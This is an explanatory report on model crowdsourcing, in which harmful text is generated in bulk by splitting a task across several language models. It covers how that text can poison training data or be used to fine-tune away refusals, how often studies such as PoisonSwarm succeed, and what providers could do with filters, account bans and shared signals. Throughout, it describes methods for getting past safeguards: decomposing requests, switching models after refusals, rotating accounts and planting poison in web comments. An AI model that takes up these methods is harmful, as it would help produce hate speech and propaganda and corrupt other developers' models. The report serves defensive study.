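# Harmful training data generated in bulk by several language models: what it can do and how to detect it

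## Bulk-generated harmful text and how it reaches training data

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Anyone who can change that writing therefore has some chance of changing the model. In training-data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants examples in a training set so that the model behaves as the attacker wants.

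Language models can now write harmful training examples in bulk, including thousands of harmful instructions, pieces of hate speech and false news articles. Companies train their models to refuse such requests, but a person can divide one writing task among several models so that a refusal by one does not stop the work. This practice is called model crowdsourcing. Anyone who assembles a training set, or judges whether an existing one is clean, then has to detect the harmful text.

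### Training, refusals and poison

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes to make the texts in the training set more likely. The basic procedure doesn't take account of who wrote a text or why, so a planted paragraph changes the parameters in the same way as an honest one.

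Developers train a language model in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large group of experts, they first collect and clean data, removing duplicates and trying to cut down harmful material. Next comes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which uses mostly web text. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often pairs of an instruction and a good answer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, use the word for any update of the parameters that adapts a model to a later task, and they point out that cheaper methods have made it possible for individual developers.

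A model that has only been pretrained will continue nearly any text, including hateful text. It learns to refuse in later stages of training. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model on the ratings. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to decline them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim volume of the same international review, reported that attackers with ten tries still got past the safeguards of major models about half the time. Models trained to refuse mostly keep the underlying knowledge, and further training can undo the refusals. Refusals also differ between models, so it is worthwhile for someone seeking harmful text to ask several.

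Synthetic data is training text written by a model, whereas older training sets held text collected from people. The fact that a model wrote a text is weak evidence that anyone meant harm by it, and curators can now hardly avoid such text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. A curator who discarded every such page would lose about a quarter of the crawlable web, plus any human writing that detectors flagged by mistake.

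Researchers have not always used the terms for poisoning attacks consistently. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning, where the attacker changes only the training data and the victim does the training, from model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Bulk text matters mainly for data poisoning. Many attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger may be a particular word or something as loose as a topic or a style of sentence. The attack success rate is how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour. A skilled attacker also wants the model to perform normally otherwise, since a drop in quality would prompt someone to investigate.

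Poisoned data can change a model's behavior without a trigger. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate category, safety alignment drift, which is a general shift in what a model will and won't do. Their experiments also show that entirely harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's existing refusals, so misbehavior after fine-tuning does not prove that the data was poisoned.

Many chatbots now fetch web documents and use them to write their answers, so a false article can lead to a false answer. This problem falls outside the definition because it doesn't change the model's parameters, and cleaning a training set doesn't prevent it.

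### Four uses for the same text

People who generate harmful text in bulk may have different aims. One is poisoning, which means planting the text in another developer's training set. The attacker needs a way to get it in. Generating more text helps less than one might expect, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports backdoors planted with about 250 documents.

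A person can also fine-tune their own copy of an open-weight model to misbehave, since anyone can download and alter its parameters without the developer's oversight. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes fine-tuning that undermines refusals by reversing the original safety training. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small number of adversarial examples severely weakened a model's guardrails. Filtering the dataset can't prevent this, because the person doing the harm chooses the data. Companies that serve language models could refuse to write the examples, but that would be a limited obstacle if sets of harmful questions with harmful answers are already public, as *Surgery* (2026), a paper on defending fine-tuning services, assumes.

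Harmful text is also published for people to read. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) worry about fleets of AI-run accounts that imitate independent voices and create a false appearance of agreement. Their own historical example suggests some caution about assuming that more output means more influence. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation of 2016, one percent of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that automation removes limits of cost and speed that held that operation back. This may well be right, but it is a forecast.

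Crawlers, the programs that copy web pages for search engines and training sets, pick up published text, and some publishers seem to be counting on this. Schroeder and colleagues call the tactic "LLM grooming" and point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, whose sites repeat the same articles across hundreds of domains, are unpleasant to use and draw few human visitors. It is reasonable to infer that the sites exist for crawlers, but that doesn't show how many of the articles any developer kept for training.

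The remaining use is defensive. To build a classifier that recognises harmful requests, a developer needs many examples of them, and hiring people to write them is slow and expensive. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a safety classifier whose training data included synthetic harmful prompts, along with harmless prompts that look harmful, so that it would learn the difference. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a model to turn harmful web text into dialogues in which an assistant declines the request. The same file of hate speech may therefore be appropriate in one project and harmful in another, and its content alone is not enough to tell which.

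*PoisonSwarm* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of model crowdsourcing. Its stated purpose is defensive, to supply data for adversarial testing and safeguards, and it measures how reliably several models together produce harmful text and how varied that text is. Despite its name, it doesn't test the text by planting it in a training set. Evidence that such text would work as poison has to come from other studies, which measure what poison does to a model but may not use crowdsourced text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), for example, wrote the poison for *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* by hand. Combining the two lines of work requires assuming that text from several models affects a trained model much as the researchers' own poison did. This assumption is plausible, since training responds to the words and not to their origin.

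### The routes in

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) states that anyone can reach pretraining data by putting content on the web, while poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the training or deployment pipeline. The claim about pretraining holds up well, but the claim about later stages is too strong, because developers often give strangers that access by asking crowds for examples or accepting uploaded files.

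Web pages are the widest route into training data. An attacker can run a site or add text to other people's sites through comment sections. Posting a comment is far from enough to get it into a training set, because the text must also survive data cleaning. To measure how hard that is, Graf and colleagues took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. They replaced the comments in their own copies with planted ones and ran the pages through the open cleaning steps used to make the Dolma 3 dataset.

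| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion of the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

Each share applies to what the previous step let through, so the chance for a page picked at random is the product of all five, about 0.13%. Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison slightly overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the 0.13% assumes someone tries every page in the archive. The study also counts every comment section as open, though some sites block automated posting in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show, and it tests only one cleaning pipeline.

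Planting comments had little effect on whether pages passed the filters. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their natural comments 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. The filters score the quality of whole documents and were not designed to detect planted text in an otherwise decent page. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. That step removed the cruder kinds of poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. Advertisements did not work for the attacker, since their text never appears in the plain text that crawlers extract.

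Shared datasets are a second route for harmful text to reach training data. Fendley and colleagues count over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for exchanging models and data, and this open access lets an attacker publish a poisoned one. A dataset that was harmless when published can also be poisoned later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that many large collections are only lists of links, and each user downloads the content separately. When a listed web address lapses, a new owner can serve different content from it. They calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images for $60. Other datasets are periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia, and a malicious edit present when the copy is made stays in it even if moderators undo the edit minutes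 later. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they examined, and six adopted checks that a downloaded item matches the original. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this sort on a web-scale dataset.

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining sets, and people often write them on request. Li and colleagues note that organisations rely on crowds of contributors or open-source communities for instruction data, and that vetting all of it is hard. A hostile contributor can submit examples along with everyone else. The contributor may also have an aim other than harmful output. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes contributors who plant examples that make the finished model reveal instructions supplied by others.

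The last route is through customer uploads, since some companies will fine-tune their model on a customer's file and host the result. *Surgery* describes the usual scenario, in which some of the file is harmful, the rest is ordinary, and the provider is fully responsible for what the new model does. Researchers studying this scenario commonly assume that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the others. That is a cautious assumption for testing a defence, not a finding that screening fails.

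OpenAI is closing this route. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company notified customers of its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026. A customer copied the notice into *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum. Under the notice, active customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Other fine-tuning services, and anyone else who accepts training files from outside, still face the problem.

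### Where a defender can act

Bengio and colleagues recommend layers of safeguards because each one has weaknesses. Li and colleagues' experiments give another reason to layer defences for fine-tuning, since a defence built for one phase of the process rarely worked against attacks from another. There are five points at which to intervene between the request for harmful text and the release of a trained model, listed here in order.

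1. The model providers. A company that serves a language model can refuse to write the text, or notice a customer who keeps asking for it. Nobody plays this part when an open-weight model runs on the attacker's own machine.
2. The source. Site owners can require a login before anyone comments. Curators can record where each text came from, handle comments separately from the page's own text, and verify downloads against the original.
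3. The content. Classifiers can flag harmful passages, and checks against domain knowledge can catch false claims or unsafe code in text that sounds entirely respectable.
4. The effect on the model. A developer can estimate how a given example would shift the model during fine-tuning and drop those that push it towards harm, however innocent they look.
5. The finished model. Testers can search it for backdoors and lost refusals before release.

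Few defenders can use all of these. A fine-tuning service seldom knows who wrote the file a customer uploads, so in practice it starts by examining the content. A team that downloads a ready-made model never sees the training data.

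## What several models produce together, and how often it works

How much harmful text an attacker can get depends on the synthesis success rate, the share of attempts that yield something usable. Published rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from how each study defined "usable".

### Two models on one task

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They reasoned that a harmful task often has parts that no model would refuse, and that different models are good at different parts. An attacker who splits the work among several models may never need to break any one model's safeguards.

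The main test was writing code with a deliberate security flaw. A language model wrote 100 programming problems, each with three flaws to plant, for a total of 300 tasks. An attempt succeeded only if GPT-4 judged that the code did its job and contained the flaw. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded in 2.0% of tasks alone, and in 3.3% when it did every part of a divided task by itself. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, never succeeded alone, but the two models together succeeded in 42.7% of tasks.

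That pair showed the largest gain of all the pairs in the experiment, and some of the others gained little.

| Model | Alone | Alone, with the task divided | Together with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Mistral 7B on its own wrote code that worked but was flawed in about a quarter of the tasks, so calling it "safe" overstates its safety. Adding Claude 3 Opus doubled that rate, which is a real effect but much smaller than the headline increase. Dividing the task without adding another model did not help, and it lowered the success rates of the two Mistral models, so the gain in this experiment came from the extra model.

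Jones and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's verdicts are a weak point. They had about 12,000 outputs to grade, and some of the team struggled to judge the code without a language model's help. In a parallel experiment with explicit images, they labelled the images themselves without knowing which system had made each one. Two models together succeeded in 14%, 30% and 54% of cases on three sets of prompts, and neither model alone got above 12% on any set, so the pattern doesn't depend on an automatic grader. However, the team did not try very hard to break the stronger models' safeguards directly, and they say a good attack on a single model might have done better on some tasks.

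### PoisonSwarm

Yan and colleagues applied the idea to generating text in bulk. PoisonSwarm splits a request into pieces that look harmless on their own and sends them to several models. When one model refuses, another takes over.

Yan and colleagues posted the paper in May 2025 and have since revised it substantially. The third version, dated 17 January 2026, renamed the method from PoisonSwarm to SwarmLaunder. The fourth, posted a week later, was titled *Jailbreak-as-a-Service++* and restored the name PoisonSwarm. The results also changed, so any figure from the paper needs its version number. The figures below come from the fourth version, which also simulates rules that providers might adopt and trains a detector on the synthetic text.

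In the main experiment, Yan and colleagues requested 100 hateful posts about each of 46 target groups, 4,600 in all. For comparison, they took human posts from Measuring Hate Speech, a public collection of 135,556 English social media posts. They also tested a plain request and four published jailbreaks, which are methods for getting a model past its refusals. An LLM judge, a language model used to grade text, decided whether each attempt had succeeded and rated toxicity from 0 to 5, which they rescaled to 0 to 1. They measured diversity by turning each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and subtracting the average similarity between posts from 1.

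| Source of the posts | Toxicity | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human posts | 0.59 | 0.53 | – |
| Plain request | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| TAP | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| PAIR | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| AVATAR | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| PoisonSwarm | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

On the judge's original scale, the synthetic posts scored 0.05 points higher for toxicity than the human posts, so it seems fair to say that this one judge found them about equally hateful.

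There is more reason to doubt the diversity scores. The plain request, which almost never worked, has the highest score in the table. The score also averages over all pairs of outputs. If that means all pairs in the set of 4,600, only about 2% of them compare two posts about the same group, so the posts about one group could be near copies of each other without changing the average much. A score of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that removing near-duplicates would miss this text.

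### What counted as a success

In the third version, Yan and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.90. They counted an output as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot". In the fourth version, they replaced this test with the LLM judge.

Searching for refusal phrases is an easy way to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed, but it can be badly wrong. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy, since a model can avoid refusing and still give nothing useful. One of the two human-labelled datasets in Mu's comparison holds 330 answers from GPT-4o mini to jailbreak attempts, none of them an explicit refusal. People judged 73 of them (22%) to be successes, while a search for refusal phrases would have counted nearly all 330 as successes. The overcount is probably smaller for hate speech, because a hateful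 post is easier to write than a correct answer to a difficult harmful question.

The success rate rose from 0.90 in the third version to 1.00 in the fourth, even though the fourth used a stricter test. The number of models also fell from nine to three, and there may have been other differences, so the two figures do not measure the same system.

LLM judges also make mistakes. Mu ran six automatic judges on the same human-labelled answers. On a mixed set of 400, the best judge agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, and the trained classifier from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, agreed 88.3% of the time. Yan and colleagues gave HarmBench's criteria to a general-purpose model instead, so neither figure applies exactly to their judge. On the 330 harder answers, one judge was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successes were real successes.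 Most answers in that set were failures, so a judge could score well on accuracy by identifying those correctly.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) checked this more closely for hate speech in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They used an LLM judge on text from nine models and labelled 900 of the texts themselves. The judge agreed with their labels on 87.6% of those texts. It labelled harmless texts hateful more often (58) than hateful texts harmless (19). It caught 91.9% of the hateful texts, so even if every text in a sample were hateful, it would label only about 92% of them hateful.

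This makes a perfect 1.00 a little odd. Either the PoisonSwarm posts were unusually blatant, or the judge scored them leniently, perhaps because the hateful request appeared next to the answer. The judge still failed 98% of the plain requests. Human labels would help settle this, but Yan and colleagues write that they did only limited human audits.

Labelling on that scale is possible. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the study that Becker and colleagues reran, had three of its authors label 11,016 outputs from six models. Two people read each text and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.846 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It fell to 0.61 for OPT, an older Meta model that often rambles, so even careful readers are unsure how to label some text.

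OPT also shows how much a change of grader can matter. Shen and colleagues counted 310 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts. Becker and colleagues repeated the same design with the same downloaded parameters and counted 742. In the sample they checked by hand, they disagreed with the judge on 36% of OPT's texts, mostly because it had labelled harmless ones hateful. Some of the increase may have other causes, and Becker and colleagues could not fully trace it.

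Harmful instructions can also look right but be useless. In a follow-up to the work of Jones and colleagues, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) studied dangerous chemistry in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They planted realistic mistakes in model-written procedures and tested whether automatic graders detected them. A grader that counted expected technical keywords detected 10.5% of the mistakes, while one that compared each answer with reference answers part by part detected 50.9%. On pairs of answers, the keyword grader agreed with human experts 75% of the time, only slightly more than the 72% achieved by always preferring the longer answer.

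Harmful instructions must be correct to be useful to someone who wants to follow them, but incorrect ones may still be useful for poisoning a model. Examples of an assistant answering harmful requests could teach the model to comply even if the answers are wrong. If so, a strict test of correctness would understate how much of the output could be used for poisoning.

### What the extra models add

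The two January versions give very different estimates of how much using several models (model crowdsourcing) matters. Without it, success fell from 0.90 to 0.38 in the third version and from 1.00 to 0.88 in the fourth. The third version's result would make model crowdsourcing central to the method, while the fourth's would make it a useful extra.

Of the three changes Yan and colleagues tested in the fourth version, removing the extra models affected success least. Removing the step that disguises the request cut success to 0.74, and removing the piece-by-piece rewriting cut it to 0.63. But removing the extra models reduced toxicity the most, from 0.60 to 0.48. On these figures, one model working through small pieces produces hateful text most of the time, and adding other models makes the text more toxic.

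Jones and colleagues had found nearly the reverse, that dividing the task achieved little until another model joined in. The results probably differ because the tasks are hard in different ways. Writing working code takes skill that the weaker models lacked, so adding a more capable model helped. Almost any model can write an abusive post, so the obstacle is refusal, which splitting the request into small pieces gets around.

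The comparison with other methods is also less even than it looks in the table. Each rival got one complete attempt on each of the three models that PoisonSwarm used, whereas PoisonSwarm could retry within each of its steps. The extra tries may explain part of its lead over AVATAR, 1.00 against 0.92.

Yan and colleagues then added model switching to other published attacks, with 1,000 test prompts for each kind, and it beat any single model on every kind. This is to be expected from arithmetic alone. Suppose three models refuse a certain kind of request 90%, 60% and 20% of the time. If their refusals were independent, all three would refuse about 11% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2), and the attacker would succeed about 89% of the time. But refusals are not independent, since models tend to refuse the same requests. In the worst case for the attacker, the other two models refuse everything the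 most permissive one refuses, and the attacker succeeds 80% of the time. The true figure lies somewhere between 80%, the success rate with the most permissive model alone, and 89%.

### Models of 2026

All three models in PoisonSwarm's main experiment date from 2024, and no one seems to have independently rerun the method on them or on newer models. The closest test is the rerun of HateBench, which made 1,836 attempts per model. It used simple requests and two old jailbreak prompts, whereas PoisonSwarm divides the task.

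| Model | Hateful texts in the 2025 study (labelled by people) | Hateful texts in the 2026 rerun (labelled by an LLM judge) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 703 | 874 |
| GPT-5-nano | not included | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not included | 0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | not included | 1,253 |

OpenAI's recent models wrote no hate speech, and its older ones wrote less than before because one or both of the old jailbreak prompts had stopped working on them. But Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model from another company, produced hateful text in 68% of attempts, even though half the basic prompts were neutral or positive. The judge tends to overcount, which probably inflates that number somewhat. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, and an attacker who splits work among several models needs only one like Mistral's.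 Not all open-weight models comply, however, since the open-weight gpt-oss-20b wrote no hate speech.

Models also find it easier to refuse a whole harmful request than to recognise a piece of one. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with five harmless-looking questions about each of 600 harmful aims. GPT-5.2 fully refused 1.8% of the questions and partly refused another 19.2%. Across all eight models, 89.7% of the answers contained no refusal. The low refusal rate is unsurprising because the questions were designed to look innocent. The study's main measure ranks models against each other, so it gives no success rate to compare with PoisonSwarm's. The study does show that partial refusals can leave enough information for the combined answer to be harmful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that agents, which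 are models that carry out tasks with software tools, also mostly refused whole harmful tasks but seldom refused the parts.

Newer models are not consistently safer when the user supplies the harmful material. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages along with ordinary tasks such as translating or summarising them. GPT-5.2 returned harmful text in 35.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Models returned harmful text least often for hate speech, in roughly one task in ten on average. An automatic classifier labelled the outputs and matched human readers about 80% of the time, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between the two GPT models is probably too large for classifier error to explain.

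Protection varies so much by subject that a result for hate speech is weak evidence about false articles or bad advice. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals in recent models including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, reports pooled non-compliance rates of about 95% for requests about violent crime and 47% for specialised advice, which covers medicine, law and finance. Models may therefore refuse requests for plausible but wrong medical text less often than requests for slurs. Yan and colleagues tested hate speech and a general set of harmful requests, and they leave other high-risk subjects to future work.

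The PoisonSwarm paper also does not report what the method costs, how long it takes, or how often the companies' services fail or cut it off. It gives no measure of uncertainty either, though this may not matter much for the success rates. If the 4,600 posts were separate attempts, chance would move a rate of 0.88 by only about 0.01 either way, far less than a change of judge could.

Cost matters more to someone who wants a fixed quantity of text. Backdoor experiments have succeeded with about 250 planted documents. An attacker would need about 284 attempts to produce that many at a success rate of 0.88, and 12,500 at 0.02, the rate for a plain request. A short program could make 12,500 attempts if they are cheap and nobody closes the account. Becker and colleagues collected 16,524 outputs. They list a $15 budget for running OpenAI's models and ran the open-weight ones on their university's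 computers.

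## Stopping the generation at the companies that serve the models

The companies that serve language models see each request before a model generates any harmful text, and they could penalize attackers for refused requests. But they mostly check requests one at a time.

### What one company can see

Model crowdsourcing exploits a weakness that Yan and colleagues call information isolation. Most safety filters judge a request without a record of the customer's other requests, other accounts or dealings with other companies. Yan and colleagues compare model crowdsourcing to money laundering, where criminals move a sum in pieces through many people's bank accounts, and note that decades of enforcement have not fully stopped laundering.

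Companies also have to decide how to handle requests that might be innocent. A content moderator may need a hateful post translated, and a model that always refused would be useless for that job. Yan and colleagues tried eight everyday instructions of this sort on harmful material from a public test set, with up to three attempts per case. On average, at least one of the three models they tested returned usable text in over 90% of cases.

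A company can do better by looking at everything a customer has asked for. Because an attacker remembers earlier conversations and the model doesn't, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose in *Magnet* that the worrying parts of all of a user's conversations be collected into a short file for a detector to read. This should catch someone who spreads a task over many sessions, but only if the sessions share a user ID. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes how attackers can evade such a defence by rotating between accounts, and suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to get. It also cites a cyber-espionage campaign whose operators split their intrusions into many plausible requests to Anthropic's models. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts, so one company can do this kind of work.

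### How much refusals differ between companies

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, measured how readily 17 models from eight companies would write propaganda. Their monitoring system collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them, and the benchmark samples 50 new ones each week. Each model gets four differently worded requests to turn each claim into a social media post, none of which mentions the claim's source. An LLM judge counts the model as complying if the post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it worse. The judge agreed with human labels 92.3% of the time.

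The table gives one model from each company, with results from late July 2026. The last column comes from a control test on 50 uncontroversial political facts.

| Model | Complied with state propaganda claims | Complied with harmless political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.3% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 61.7% | 96% |
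| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63.8% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66.5% | 91% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 75.6% | 99% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 90.7% | 96% |

A model can have a low figure in the middle column without having recognised propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to add advice about journalistic ethics to any political post, and the judge counted that as watering the claim down. Kimi K3 complied with only 24% of a further set of claims that were critical of China but factually grounded, and Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of those 200 requests before the model could answer. Models can also become less strict from one version to the next. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of the propaganda requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor.

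As with hate speech, an attacker needs only one permissive model, so cutting Claude Haiku's rate from 9% to zero would achieve little while Ministral 14B is available. The Ministral models also added invented details that made the claim more harmful in 62% to 67% of their answers. All the requests were in English and asked for short posts, and Quelle and colleagues suspect that compliance is higher in other languages. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* covered a separate benchmark of Russian disinformation that also put Anthropic's models at the top and Mistral's in the bottom third.

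Quelle and colleagues reached all 17 models through OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. A reseller may therefore see every part of a task split across several companies' models when each developer sees only its own part, so resellers are a sensible place to monitor accounts.

### A simulation of filters, bans and sharing

In the fourth version of their paper, Yan and colleagues simulated what companies could do together. The simulation had five imaginary providers, three Chinese and two Western, with an average of 3.8 models each. They took the chance of success at each step of the attack from tests on real models, ran the simulation 10,000 times, and counted the attacker's failed requests and banned accounts.

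The simulated providers could use three defences. The first was a filter in front of the models. Simulations had either no filter, one that rejected at least half of all requests, or one that rejected at least 80%. The second was a ban on any account that had set off the safeguards ten times. The third was sharing a banned account's "fingerprint", such as its email address, network address and pattern of use. Providers kept it to themselves, shared it within their region, or shared it among all five. The attacker could stay with one provider or move between them, and use accounts one after another or in parallel.

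Strict filters combined with bans forced the attacker to go through more accounts. When the ban policy was lax, filters did little, and the attacker's costs stayed close to those with no filter. When providers did not share their bans, the attacker continued the work by moving it to another provider at low cost. Even picking providers at random substantially reduced the number of bans. Yan and colleagues present the sizes of these effects only in charts. Because the inputs are assumptions, the directions of the effects are more informative than their exact sizes.

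Rough arithmetic, separate from the simulation, shows why bans matter so much. Under the simulation's settings, one finished item takes about ten successful requests. If a filter rejects half of all requests, the attacker can expect one refusal per success, or ten per item. If it rejects 80%, the attacker can expect four per success, or 40 per item. Yan and colleagues also considered an attacker who wants 200 items, which earlier work had found was enough to undo a model's safety training. That attacker can expect 2,000 refusals with the weaker filter and 8,000 with the stronger one. Dividing these totals by the number of refusals that triggers a ban gives the number of accounts the attacker uses up.

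| Provider bans an account after | Accounts used up, filter rejects 50% | Accounts used up, filter rejects 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 refusals | 400 | 1,600 |
| 10 refusals | 200 | 800 |
| 50 refusals | 40 | 160 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are for an attacker who keeps retrying until each step works, using models that refuse nothing. Registering eight hundred accounts seems feasible, since *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes fraudsters who registered thousands in bulk on a ride-hailing platform to exploit its discount codes.

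The same arithmetic suggests that sharing only the bans would be a weak measure. Suppose an attacker uses the same identity at five companies, each of which bans a customer after ten refusals. Without sharing, the identity lasts for 50 refusals. With sharing, an attacker who uses one company at a time loses the identity everywhere after ten. But an attacker who spreads the requests evenly isn't banned anywhere until the 46th refusal, so sharing makes almost no difference. To catch that attacker sooner, the companies would have to pool their running counts of refusals, which means exchanging information about customers whom none of them has banned yet.

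The simulation has other limits. Yan and colleagues modelled refusals as probabilities, while a real filter reacts to the wording of a request. An attacker may learn which wordings pass, or find that a filter rejects the same text every time. The simulation used no real accounts, so the results don't show how often two companies could recognise the same person behind different email and network addresses. It also included no honest customers, so it can't show how many of them a given policy would ban. It provides good evidence that filters without bans are easy to defeat, but only suggests how well sharing would work.

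### What companies share in 2026

Companies share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats to their most advanced models. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and planned a trial with companies outside the Forum.

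The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief, lists three categories of information that members may share: weaknesses in models, including jailbreaks and data poisoning; threats, including possible attackers; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. Hate speech and propaganda are not on the list. A member that caught a customer mass-producing hateful posts could perhaps share the jailbreak, but whether it could share the customer's details is less clear.

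The Forum's limited membership is a bigger gap. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, half of the companies in InfoOps Bench, do not belong to it, and neither does OpenRouter. An attacker banned by every member could still use the most permissive models in the table.

Members have recently started to share information about distillation, which is training a new model on another model's answers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. Detecting distillation is a similar problem because the evidence is scattered among companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a think tank's list of what companies could usefully exchange, including account indicators, network origins,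 patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hashed prompt is a code computed from the prompt's text, which lets two companies check whether they received the same text without showing it to each other. With ordinary hashing, changing one word changes the code, so comparing hashes would do little against an attacker who rewords every request.

### What sharing would cost

Competition law is the obstacle that companies mention most. Rivals that exchange information can be accused of colluding, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reported that the three companies were unsure how much they could legally share. Chris Meserole, who directs the Forum, asked for clear guidance on this at a congressional hearing in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Just Security quotes him as saying that antitrust concerns had kept the Forum's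 members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

American competition officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The Justice Department's Stanley Woodward invited the labs to come in and discuss specific concerns. The analysis suggests modelling guidance on a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical signs of an attack, as distinct from information about prices, output or customers. A list of abusive accounts is hard to classify under that distinction because it is both a sign of an attack and a list of customers.

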